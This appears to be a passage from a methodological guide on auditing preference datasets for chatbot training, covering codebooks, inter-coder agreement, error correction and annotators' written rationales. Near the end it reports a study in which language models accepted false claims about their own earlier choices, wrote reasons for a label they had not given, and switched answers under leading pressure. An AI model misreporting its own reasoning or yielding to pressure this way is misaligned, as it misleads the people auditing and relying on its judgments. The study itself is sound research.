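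The agreement of 0.85 shows that the coders could apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories measure what annotators valued. The published examples suggest that they mostly measure the conversation's topic. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggested calling a woman a "Wombo". The coders filed this exchange under civility and tolerance, although Obi and colleagues cite it as an example of unethical content. Another user asked which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the assistant answered that the United States military does. The coders filed this exchange under wisdom and knowledge, even though the assistant didn't answer the question.

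The clearest evidence comes from comparing the two sides of HH. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones. Information seeking made up 31.71% and 31.82%, and justice and rights 1.76% of both. If the categories captured what annotators preferred, at least some of these shares should differ noticeably. (WebGPT and Alpaca offer no such comparison, because Obi and colleagues classified only one answer to each question or instruction.)

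The classifier's setup makes a difference even harder to find. It read at most 128 tokens (pieces of words) from each conversation, or roughly 100 words. If it kept the beginning and dropped the rest, as such software usually does, it never reached the final response in many of the longer conversations. It would then have read the same text for both conversations in a pair and classified them the same way.

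The shares are still a useful description of what people talked about, and they partly result from how Bai and colleagues collected the data. About 73% of HH is the helpful part, so the large amount of information seeking is unsurprising. The model's purpose determines whether 3% about justice is too little. A developer would also want to know whether the responses in that 3% are good.

### Choosing between theory and data

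The three codebooks would treat the basil pair very differently.

| Codebook | Where the codes come from | What it would record for the basil pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 400 HH conversations | The question about the soil is unhelpful; the advice to water fits no category |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 disagreements | An unclear prompt, if the annotators disagreed |
| Obi and colleagues | 120 articles | Information seeking, whichever response won |

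The main advantage of codes from theory is that they can reveal what is missing from the data. Someone reading a few hundred HH conversations probably wouldn't write a code for animal rights, because the subject rarely comes up. An auditor whose codebook already has that category can see how rare it is. An auditor can also apply the same theoretical codes to several datasets and compare the results, as Obi and colleagues did.

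Categories drawn from theory may fit the data badly. In Obi and colleagues' study, over two-thirds of the conversations fell into two categories that differ mainly in whether the user wants information for immediate use or for deeper understanding, which a short question often doesn't reveal. The link with theory can also be loose. Obi and colleagues cite only seven articles for information seeking, their largest category, and most of those are about utilitarianism and related moral theories. The examples in the category's definition, such as asking the way to the airport, look much more like requests to a chatbot. The researchers seem to have adapted the theory to the data.

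Codes built from the data fit it better and can pick up things no theory would predict, like an assistant that outputs a placeholder instead of a word. But they reflect the sample and the people who read it. If Zhang and colleagues had read only HelpSteer2, where they found no disagreements over pairs of refusals, they probably would not have needed separate codes for different kinds of refusal. Software can also build such codes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that automatically derives written principles from preference data.

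For most audits it makes sense to start with the data and bring in theory before the trial coding. The auditor drafts codes from open reading, then compares them with an existing list, such as the seven values or a developer's safety policy, and adds any category that would matter if it turned up, because coders might not otherwise look for it. For a set of gardening questions, the list might suggest a code for *unsafe advice*, even if no pair read so far recommends a dangerous pesticide. If the final 300 pairs contain no examples either, the auditor can report that unsafe advice probably affects no more than about 1% of the dataset.

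## Checking coders for disagreement and bias

If one person reads 300 pairs and finds no unsafe advice, someone else with the same codebook might still find three cases. Auditors usually test for this by giving some of the pairs to a second coder, who doesn't see the first coder's decisions, and comparing the two sets of codes. The comparison can show that the result depends on who is reading, but even when the coders agree, both may have made the same mistake.

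### The double-coding in the HH audit

In the HH audit, one person coded each of the roughly 4,200 conversations. As a check, Chehbouni and colleagues coded 400 randomly chosen conversations twice, with these totals:

| Category | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 184 | 183 |
| Harmful | 162 | 170 |
| Acceptable | 54 | 60 |
| Sum | 400 | 413 |

The second column adds up to 413, so it must contain at least one misprint. Cohen's kappa was 0.50. Chehbouni and colleagues don't give the raw agreement, but it follows from kappa and the totals. If each coder had assigned categories at random in these proportions, they would have agreed on about 39% of conversations. A kappa of 0.50 means that their actual agreement was halfway between 39% and 100%, or about 70%. The misprint barely affects this estimate.

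The coders therefore categorized about 120 of the 400 conversations differently. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the similar totals suggest the categorization is reliable, but coders can reach similar totals while disagreeing about many individual conversations. For example, the invented table below has a kappa of 0.50 and nearly the published totals.

| | Second coder: unhelpful | Second coder: harmful | Second coder: acceptable |
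|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: unhelpful** | 136 | 36 | 12 |
| **First coder: harmful** | 34 | 112 | 16 |
| **First coder: acceptable** | 10 | 14 | 30 |

Here the first coder calls 36 conversations unhelpful that the second calls harmful, and the reverse happens 34 times, so these disagreements nearly cancel out in the coders' totals. One coder calls 54 conversations acceptable and the other calls 58, but they agree on only 30.

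Given the published figures, the two coders may never have labeled the same conversation acceptable. With the totals in the invented table, kappa for that category could be anything from −0.16 to 0.96 while the overall kappa stayed at 0.50. An audit should therefore publish the full table of one coder's decisions against the other's, or at least a separate kappa for each category.

Chehbouni and colleagues attribute the kappa score partly to the sample size. A small sample makes the estimate less precise but doesn't systematically lower it. With 400 conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.43 to 0.57, and a larger sample would mainly have narrowed it.

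They call 0.50 "moderate" agreement, which matches a widely used scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary", as McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) note in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, gives 0.80 as the customary minimum and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions. No single threshold suits every audit, because some findings would hold despite many coding errors, while others would change with just a few.

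### Which disagreements are mistakes

Chehbouni and colleagues describe two of the disputed conversations. In one, the assistant says it wouldn't call itself a supporter of Black Lives Matter because it would prefer the movement to be more careful and less confrontational. One coder called this harmful and the other acceptable. In the other, a user asks about the "gayest" thing the assistant has seen. The assistant gives a definition based on stereotypes, then says it still doesn't understand the question. One coder called this harmful and the other unhelpful.

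The second dispute looks easy to settle because the response fits two categories and the coders had to choose one. Giving "harmful" priority, or letting coders apply both codes, would probably have been enough. The first dispute is harder because the coders may have understood the response in the same way but disagreed about whether mild criticism of a movement against racism is harmful.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, adopt a scale that helps to separate such cases. At one end is manifest content, which anyone can observe, such as the number of words in a response. If coders disagree about it, somebody made a mistake. In the middle are latent patterns, such as whether a response amounts to a refusal, which need some interpretation, but clear guidelines can settle most cases. At the other end is projective content, such as whether a remark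 is sexist, which people judge from their own experience and beliefs. Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep and analyse disagreements about projective content.

They also warn against defining disagreements away, and retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting coders to agree, and succeeded. But their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

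A result can also be useful when agreement is low. Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether 50 questions from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based answer. A strict content filter had flagged these questions, and a more lenient one had let them through. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, but the average ratings mostly leaned towards yes, and Kraus and Kroll chose the strict filter. They wanted to know how a product's users would judge such questions overall, and had recruited people who resembled those users. Ratings from two researchers with an alpha of 0.21 couldn't have supported the same conclusion, because two researchers don't represent the users.

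### Correcting a percentage for coding errors

For codes that do have a right answer, an auditor can calculate how errors affect a percentage. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the share of truly acceptable responses that the coder marks as acceptable. Specificity is the share of all other responses that the coder correctly leaves out. The observed share mixes correct and incorrect decisions:

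observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The rates in the table are invented because nobody has measured them for the HH audit. Each result is for one category, treated as a separate yes-or-no decision.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of acceptable responses (observed: 11.8%) | True share of harmful responses (observed: 43.7%) |
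|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 10.5% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 3% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 2% | 42% |

For a rare category, specificity matters most. If only 3% of 4,200 responses (126) are acceptable, a coder with a sensitivity of 0.70 finds 88 of them. With a specificity of 0.90, the same coder wrongly accepts about 407 of the other 4,074. The coder therefore accepts 495 responses, the published 11.8%, and more than four-fifths of them don't belong in the category. For a category close to half the data, whether the figure is too high or too low depends on which kind of error is more common. A coder who overlooks many harmful responses but rarely marks a harmless one as harmful will report too low a figure.

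Acceptable responses are almost certainly a minority of the preferred responses. By the same formula, if half were really acceptable, a coder could have reported 11.8% only by missing more than three-quarters of them, and an error rate that high is hard to believe. Whether the true share is 3% or 12% is much less certain.

To estimate the error rates, the auditor needs a fairly large set of responses with more trustworthy codes, for example from three experienced readers who discuss each response. Suppose these readers consider 200 responses unacceptable and the coder agrees on 190. Specificity is then 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 0.97. If sensitivity is exactly 0.70, the corrected share of acceptable responses could be from about 5% to 14%. That range is far wider than the sampling margin of about one point, so some of the time spent reading 4,200 conversations would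 have been better used to check the codes.

Without expert codes, a second coder can still help to estimate a category's true share. Suppose two coders have the same error rates, including a sensitivity of 0.70, and make their mistakes independently. If the true share of the acceptable category is 10.5% and specificity is 0.95, kappa for that category should be about 0.38. If the true share is 3% and specificity is 0.90, kappa should be only about 0.10. A separate kappa for the category would have helped to tell these two cases apart. But this works only if the coders' mistakes are independent, and often they aren't.

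### Mistakes that coders share

Suppose 40 of 400 responses contain a mild political opinion, which the codebook's author would not count as harmful. If both coders guess, they'll disagree on about 20 of the 40, and the auditor will notice the problem. If both consider such opinions harmful, they'll agree on all 40. Agreement will be five percentage points higher than if they had guessed, and the reported share of harmful responses will be ten points too high.

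Coders who work together often have the same education, politics and first language, so they may make the same assumptions. A good test is to give 50 of the pairs and the written codebook to someone from outside the team. If the original coders reach a kappa of 0.80 with each other but only 0.50 with the newcomer, they're probably relying on assumptions they never wrote down.

Coders may also want a particular result. The coders in the HH audit also wrote the paper, and a critical audit is more interesting if it finds many bad responses. There's no sign that this influenced their coding, but the double-coding couldn't have revealed it. McDonald and colleagues recommend using several coders to reduce this kind of bias, which helps most when at least one coder doesn't know what the auditor expects to find. It also helps to look for counterexamples. One team member could take 50 responses coded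 as harmful and make the best case that each is acceptable, and the team could report how many codes the other members then changed.

Knowing which response was preferred can also bias all the coders in the same way. For example, if they all distrust the dataset, they may focus on the preferred response's faults. The HH coders read only preferred responses, so they always knew. An auditor can avoid this by mixing preferred and rejected responses and hiding the labels. To measure the effect, the auditor could show the label for a random 200 of 400 responses and compare how often coders use "harmful" in each half. With 200 responses in each half, only a difference of about ten percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

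Training coders to agree can create agreement without making the codes better. Obi and colleagues' coders agreed well after practising together, yet their categories seem mostly to record a conversation's topic. Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, gives two examples from health research. In one, a medical illustrator who coded interviews alongside a senior researcher often deferred to them. In the other, team members conceded one passage in return for support on another, and rarely recorded doing so. These are one researcher's recollections, so they can't show how common such bargaining is.

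Halpin suggests that coders write down their reasoning separately, compare codes anonymously before they talk, and ask someone to argue against the dominant view. The team should also keep a record of how it settled each dispute, and calculate agreement from the decisions coders made before the discussion.

Finally, coders' standards may change as they read. After a thousand violent requests, a tip about shoplifting may no longer seem harmful, and two coders who read the same material in the same order may change together. To detect this drift, the auditor can mix 50 early responses in with the last ones to be coded again. Suppose a coder changes 18 of the 50 codes. If about half the changes go from harmful to acceptable and half the other way, the coder is inconsistent but hasn't drifted. If 15 go from harmful to acceptable and only three the other way, the coder has almost certainly become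 more lenient, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. Reading the responses in random order keeps drift from being mistaken for a difference between sources or topics.

### What to say about the coders' backgrounds

Chehbouni and colleagues also attribute their agreement score to the coders' demographic characteristics. That's plausible, but comparing two coders can't confirm it, because any two people differ in many ways. An auditor who wants to know whether background matters needs several coders from each demographic group, all reading the same responses.

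Many qualitative researchers describe their positionality so that readers can judge how it may have affected the analysis. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this tradition with 101 papers on labelling subjective text, and reports that most labelling projects don't record their annotators' positionality. It recommends asking annotators about relevant experiences, values and beliefs as well as their age or nationality. The same information about an audit's coders would be useful.

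Wan and colleagues describe being an insider or outsider to a community as a matter of degree, with advantages on both sides. A coder who belongs to a group may recognise an insult that others miss, but may also take for granted what an outsider would question. A single gay coder could not settle whether the "gayest" response is harmful, since gay people may disagree about it too, but might still notice something the other coders had overlooked.

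Such statements can easily become a formality. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, analysed how 919 publications cite the 2019 paper on reliability. They criticise researchers who disclose their identities or count codes without explaining how they reached their interpretations. A list of the coders' genders and nationalities tells a reader little about the Black Lives Matter response. An invented entry with more practical use might read: *Neither coder has lived in the United States. They disagreed on 9 of the 14 responses about American protest movements, so we report results with and without those responses.*

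### The dispute over agreement statistics

Some qualitative researchers think agreement between coders is the wrong thing to measure. McDonald and colleagues examined 251 qualitative papers published from 2016 to 2018 at two conferences on how people use computers. Only 32 reported an agreement statistic, and six of those gave a simple percentage, which doesn't correct for agreement by chance. More than half of the 251 described reaching agreement in some form, often through discussion.

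The best-known critics are Braun and Clarke, who in *One size fits all?* distinguish three kinds of thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in texts:

| Approach | How the codes develop | Agreement statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Coding reliability | The researchers fix a codebook early, and several coders apply it separately | Expected |
| Codebook | The researchers use a structured list of codes, which they may revise as they read | Usually not used as a measure of quality |
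| Reflexive | The analyst develops codes freely while reading, without a fixed list | Rejected |

The audits by Chehbouni, Zhang, Obi and their colleagues are closest to the coding reliability approach in this table, because they count categories and report agreement. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis*, an article about fathers in prison, describes this approach as assuming that the data contain patterns that proper methods can find, although never perfectly.

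Braun and Clarke reject agreement statistics for much the same reason they reject saturation. If meaning comes partly from the analyst, two analysts with different experience should see different things, and asking them to remove "bias" makes no sense. They call demonstrations of coding reliability in reflexive analysis, their own method, "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

Their objection has some force in an audit. Suppose one analyst concludes, after several readings, that annotators reward the assistant for deferring to users even when the users are wrong. Another sees only good manners. If the two have to agree, they may settle on a code such as *contains a polite phrase*. They'll apply it consistently, but it leaves out the first analyst's idea.

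O'Connor and Joffe, in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), acknowledge that measuring agreement between coders is controversial, but argue that it can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. McDonald and colleagues see a strong case for agreement statistics when findings depend on counts, and also recommend them when several coders divide up the material or apply codes chosen in advance. They advise against using the statistics when the codes are only a step towards an interpretation, and add that demanding agreement can suppress the views of marginalised groups.

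McDonald and colleagues followed this advice in their own review. Two of them sorted 70 papers by how far they relied on qualitative methods, reached a kappa of 0.85, and then divided the rest. They didn't calculate agreement for simpler facts, such as whether a paper reported a statistic, which seems sensible. They also suggest that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder, but how much interpretation a code requires is a better guide to that than how many options it has. "Is this response harmful?" is a yes-or-no question, and the coders in the HH audit often disagreed about it.

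Much of the dispute disappears once the auditor says what the audit is meant to establish. In a review of 31 health papers, Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, themselves put the main emphasis on whether a study's methods fit its aims and assumptions. For the four kinds of claim in an audit, that suggests the following:

| Claim | What the auditor should provide |
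|---|---|
| A problem exists in the data | The example itself, so that readers can judge it; no statistic is needed |
| How common the problem is | Independent double-coding, with agreement and error rates for each code |
| What annotators took the instruction to mean | A reasoned interpretation with quotations and counterexamples, checked with the annotators where possible |
| What caused their choices | An experiment; neither agreement between coders nor a persuasive interpretation is enough |

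Reflexive analysis can't support a claim such as "43.7% of preferred responses are harmful". A developer who plans to delete those responses needs to know whether another reader would pick the same ones. Reflexive analysis can still suggest what to count. The analyst who noticed deference could define a narrower code, such as *the assistant withdraws a correct statement after the user objects*, and two coders could apply it to new pairs. The resulting percentage would describe only that behaviour, so the wider claim about deference would still rest on the analyst's argument.

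### Dividing the work between two coders

In the earlier plan, one coder reads 300 random pairs to measure how common each problem is. If a second coder independently reads a random 100 of them and the results resemble those for HH, kappa will have a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. That's precise enough to detect a codebook that isn't working, but not to tell a kappa of 0.50 from one of 0.60.

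A random sample of 100 pairs is a poor check on rare codes. If the first coder finds dangerous instructions in six of the 300 pairs, the second would see only about two of them. It's better to give the second coder all six, mixed with 94 random pairs from the other 294, without marking which are which. The auditor then has to weight the results, because rare cases make up a larger share of the sample than of the full 300.

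Suppose the second coder confirms the six and finds one more among the 94, and the first coder agrees that it was an oversight. At a rate of one miss in 94, the first coder would have missed about three in all 294, so the true number is probably nearer nine than six. The estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from one missed pair to about 17. For a harm this serious, the second coder should read all 300.

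## Coding the reasons annotators write

Two coders can agree about what a pair contains and still not know which feature influenced the annotator's choice. In the basil example, the annotator preferred the response that advised watering every morning over the one that asked two questions about soil and sun. If the annotator had added "gives me something to do right away", a coder would have some reason to think that directness mattered more than tone. How far the coder can rely on that comment depends on how the developer collected it and on how well people know why they choose.

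### How developers collect rationales

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, is the main public example of annotators' written reasons for preferring one chat response to another. It added preferences and rationales to the HelpSteer2 dataset. After rating the two responses, each annotator said which was better and by how much, and explained the choice in a free-text box. The released set has 24,698 rationales, averaging four sentences each.

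Other projects ask at a different time or in a different form, and each option has its own weakness.

| How the developer asks | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | Annotators commit themselves to criteria first | Thinking about reasons may change the choice |
| Just after the choice | The label is already fixed | Annotators may defend the choice instead of recalling how they made it |
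| Much later | The developer can pick the most interesting pairs | Annotators may have to work out a new reason |
| Free text | Unexpected reasons can come up | Many answers are vague |
| Highlighted words | The coder knows which words the annotator relied on | The coder doesn't know what the annotator made of them |
| Required | Every choice has a reason | Some of the text is filler |
| Optional | Annotators write when they have something to say | The reasons over-represent choices that people feel strongly about |

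Counting the reasons in comments can badly misrepresent why annotators made their choices if they comment on some kinds of choices more often than others. Suppose annotators base 100 of 1,000 choices on safety, and they comment on 60 of those but only 140 of the other 900. Safety then accounts for 30% of the comments but only 10% of the choices.

The person who writes the reason may not be the person who made the choice. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) points out that e-SNLI, a well-known set of explanations for natural language inference, has this flaw because one group of people supplied the labels and another explained them afterwards. Such explanations show how someone could justify a label, but not necessarily why the annotator gave it.

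An auditor should also ask which rationales the developer discarded. Wang and colleagues wanted a uniform format, so they dropped the roughly 2,000 rationales (7.6%) in which annotators never said which response was better. Some annotators had listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses. Others had called the two equally good, which the rating scale did not allow. Dropping these rationales does little harm to training, but they are some of the most useful for an audit because they show where annotators had to choose without having a preference.

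### Criterion, direction and evidence

A coder can record the criterion each reason appeals to, whether it counts for or against a response, and the evidence it cites. A sample rationale in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines shows why all three matter. The prompt asks for four ways to increase oxygen emissions, listed under lower-case letters starting from "d". One response does this. The other starts with a capital "D" and recommends exercise, which uses up oxygen. The rationale gives three reasons for preferring the first response.

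| Reason given | Criterion | Direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other response uses a capital letter | Following instructions | Against the rejected response | Visible in the text |
| It has incorrect facts about respiration | Correctness | Against the rejected response | Names a topic, so the coder has to find the error |
| It is not coherent or fluent | Coherence | Against the rejected response | None |

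A count of criteria can mislead if it doesn't record whether annotators are praising or criticising. If 40 rationales mention length, annotators may praise detail in 25 and complain about padding in 15, and a developer would respond very differently to each. Another sample rationale in the guidelines includes praise for additional facts about photosynthesis, but under the same guidelines annotators must penalise irrelevant extra information. A single code for "length" would combine praise for the extra facts with complaints about padding.

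Coders often learn the most by checking the evidence an annotator cites against the pair of responses. If an annotator praises a response for accuracy but the fact they cite is wrong, the label is probably an error, and the annotator may have cared about accuracy but not checked it. Reasons that cite no evidence, such as "better overall", should get their own code, because leaving them out would make annotators look more specific than they were.

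### Two counts of the same rationales

Wang and colleagues used two automatic methods to count how often rationales mention the five HelpSteer2 qualities. In one, they looked for keywords among the 500 most frequent words. In the other, a language model answered yes or no to questions such as whether the rationale discussed "the correctness or completeness of the response(s)".

| Quality | Rationales with a keyword | Rationales the model marked |
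|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% |

The model's figures are five to thirteen times as high as those from the keyword counts. Wang and colleagues expected the keyword counts to be too low, since an annotator can call a response helpful without using one of six listed words. They note that both methods rank the qualities in a similar order. However, correctness ranks first by one method and helpfulness by the other, and verbosity and coherence also change places.

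The two methods give different results partly because they define the qualities differently. The keyword list counts "understanding" towards correctness, while the model is asked about "helpfulness or understanding". Neither method comes with a check against human coders. The model's question also doesn't separate praise from complaints, so the 23.6% for verbosity includes both. The safest reading is that annotators wrote about helpfulness and correctness much more than about complexity. A claim that 61% of them cared about correctness would need support from a hand-coded sample.

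The counts also leave out the reasons of annotators who preferred the other response, because they come from a subset with one rationale per pair, always written by an annotator who agreed with the overall result. An auditor can avoid this by sampling from the full set.

Wang and colleagues also had the model look for 24 other factors. It found stylistic ones, such as friendliness or humour, in only 5.9% of rationales, and flattery of the user's views or style in 1.4%. They see this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the guidelines ranked instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. An annotator who knew this ranking and preferred a response for its friendliness would have had good reason to cite one of the listed criteria instead.

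Some influences on annotators' choices would rarely appear in their rationales. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response people read last made a stronger impression. If reading order did affect choices, coding the rationales would be unlikely to reveal it, because few people would give it as their reason.

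Training on rationales did not help much either. A model that learned only which response was better scored 90.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses. Models that also learned to write out the reasons scored 88.1 at best. Wang and colleagues caution that they had fewer than 7,000 pairs and gave annotators little guidance on how to write their reasons. Writing an explanation is also harder than picking the better response, so the lower score doesn't show that the reasons were false.

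### Six themes from thirteen designers

HelpSteer2-Preference chose its categories in advance, while *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) derived them from the rationales. In *DesignPref*, twenty professional designers each compared 600 pairs of phone screens designed by language models. They agreed only slightly on which was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25). Thirteen of them later explained their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, where the group had split 55 to 45 or closer, producing 1,378 rationales.

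A program divided the rationales into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings. GPT-5 then named the groups and merged them into six themes, here in order of frequency:

1. clean layout and readability
2. primary actions and controls
3. modernity and polish
4. colour, contrast and theme
5. organisation of information and ease of scanning
6. clarity of icons

The list is a plausible first draft of a codebook, but it has no rules for doubtful cases, and Peng and colleagues report no human coding to compare it with. "Clean layout" and "ease of scanning" look hard to separate, and two coders would probably need several rounds of revision before they could count them.

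The themes also don't record which direction a reason favors, which is what people disagree about on contested pairs. Designers on both sides might cite readability and mean opposite things by it. To address this, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the reasons from each side of a pair and describe the trade-off in a second analysis. Four kinds of disagreement recurred: sparse or dense screens, light or dark styles, decorative images or plain utility, and one prominent button or many visible features. These are more useful to a developer than the six themes because each identifies two things a designer could want.

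The designers explained their earlier choices after being shown them, which weakens the evidence. Peng and colleagues had noticed some of them changing their answers while deciding. On a close pair, a designer might well have chosen differently the second time, but they were asked only for their reasons. Asking them to choose again before showing them their earlier choice would have revealed how many still held the preference they were explaining.

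### Reasons that come after the choice

Psychologists have doubted such explanations since 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments on why people think they do things. In the best known, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position, and they cited supposed differences between the stockings instead. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, uses the experiment as a standard example. It defines confabulation roughly as giving a reason without knowing the real one and without intending to deceive.

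The stocking experiment is an extreme case because the stockings were identical, so no reason based on quality could be true. Responses in a preference pair nearly always differ, so an annotator who cites a difference may be right. The experiment shows that people can produce a reason when they have none, but not how often they do.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. Participants saw photographs of two faces and picked the one they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps, and in their explanations they often described features of the face they had rejected.

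Giving reasons may also change the preference itself. This is a form of reactivity, in which the method of studying a judgment changes it. In a 1991 paper, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Ratings from students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam matched experts' ratings less well than ratings from students who simply rated the jams. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people favour reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to fit. Experts are a debatable standard for taste in jam, and pausing to think may well improve labels on factual questions. Still, a developer who asks for reasons before the choice could shift labels towards whatever is easiest to describe, such as format.

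Asking annotators for reasons after they choose keeps the question from influencing the current label, but it may still influence the next one. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cite studies in which people came to like an option more within seconds of it being secretly swapped in for their choice. An annotator who has just praised brevity may likewise look for it in the next pair. To measure this, a developer could ask a random half of the annotators for reasons and compare the two halves' choices on the same pairs.

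### Choice blindness with chat responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the face experiment with pairs from HH. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of these ten pairs, the page showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

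One participant, asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star, chose a response about the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer *is* a planet. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Most of the justifications were not like this one. Wu had language models classify all 200 by which response they described, followed by a manual check:

| Type of justification | Number | Share |
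|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the response the participant had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped-in response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too generic to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 21% are clear cases of people explaining a choice they had not made. A larger number of participants gave reasons that fitted their real choice, even though they had a different text in front of them. They may have settled on a reason while choosing and barely looked at the new page. An earlier experiment, *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, similarly found that people who missed a swap could recall their original choice fairly accurately.

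Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share of swaps that went undetected, 86–94%, assumes the 200 trials were independent. But they came from 50 people, and someone who notices one swap is likely to watch for the next. Eleven participants made all 18 detections. Depending on how the detections were spread among them, the 200 trials carry about as much information as 86 to 126 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 83–95%, which makes little difference to the main result.

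The task's design matters more. The justification page didn't show the two responses side by side or identify them by letter, so participants could notice a swap only by remembering what they had read. Many professional annotation tools keep both responses on screen. Some pairs were also very similar, since Wu required a difference of only a little more than a tenth of their characters. Participants' choices matched the published HH labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many had no strong preference to defend.

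The coding rule was also strict. A participant who criticised the displayed response without saying it was the wrong one counted as not having noticed. Eleven of the 50 participants objected to a swap, and another nine described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 showed some awareness.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that in much apparent choice blindness, people notice the swap but don't report it. They tested 64 people with photographs and faces, swapping eight choices each, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials even when participants said nothing, and participants later admitted to noticing swaps they had let pass. They may have assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the computer had failed. Participants also caught swaps between clearly different pictures more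 often.

Grassi and colleagues call these results conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. But pupils might also widen in a reaction that never reaches awareness, and participants identified the missed swaps only after learning about the trick. The evidence is still strong enough that Wu's 91% should not be treated as the share of annotators who didn't know what they had chosen.

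For an audit, it matters less whether people failed to notice the swap or noticed and kept quiet, because either way they wrote fluent reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu found that these reasons were no different from genuine ones in length or in the time they took to write, so an auditor can't spot confabulation by looking for short or hasty rationales. The 21% figure also doesn't transfer to ordinary datasets, where nobody swaps the responses.

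### The same test on AI annotators

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, all released in 2024 or 2025, using 200 HH pairs. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

A model in this test doesn't need to remember its earlier answer, because that answer is still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first answer that gave only the choice, without an explanation. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every false statement. The paper's abstract describes a surge "from near-zero to over 50%", which fits DeepSeek-R1 much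 better than the fifteen models as a whole.

Open pressure worked on nearly all of the models. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error invalidated the results for two others.) Switching is not always a mistake on pairs this close, but it means that a leading question can determine both the label and the reason.

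In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first rejected a response as unhelpful and repetitive. After the false statement, it praised the same response as focused and clear. An auditor who asks a model to explain the labels in a finished dataset may get this kind of defence for any label. To check for this, the auditor can give the model the reversed label for a sample of pairs. If the model defends both labels equally well, its explanations are not evidence for either. Reasons that a model writes before its label are somewhat more useful, since they are at least part of the text from which it produces the label.

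### Whether stated reasons predict choices

If rationales were mostly confabulation, the criteria people cite would poorly predict their choices. Two recent studies tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI model draft. The 16 invented scenarios varied in urgency, effort, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Across 750 choices, the effort an email required correlated at 0.60 with how often people wanted help, while urgency had a correlation of about zero. Yet urgency came first when participants ranked the four factors afterwards. They mentioned it in 20.3% of the reasons they gave immediately and in 66% of their later reflections.

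The results support a milder conclusion than the complete inversion of people's preferences that Lai and colleagues describe. Urgency and effort were nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. The later reflections mentioned 2.8 themes each, against 1.03 in the immediate reasons, and urgency rose only from about 20% to 24% of all themes mentioned. The headline figures also understate how often the immediate reasons concerned effort. The complexity of the email was cited in 14.7% of them, and another 12.8% said that it was too simple to need help, which together outnumber the mentions of urgency.

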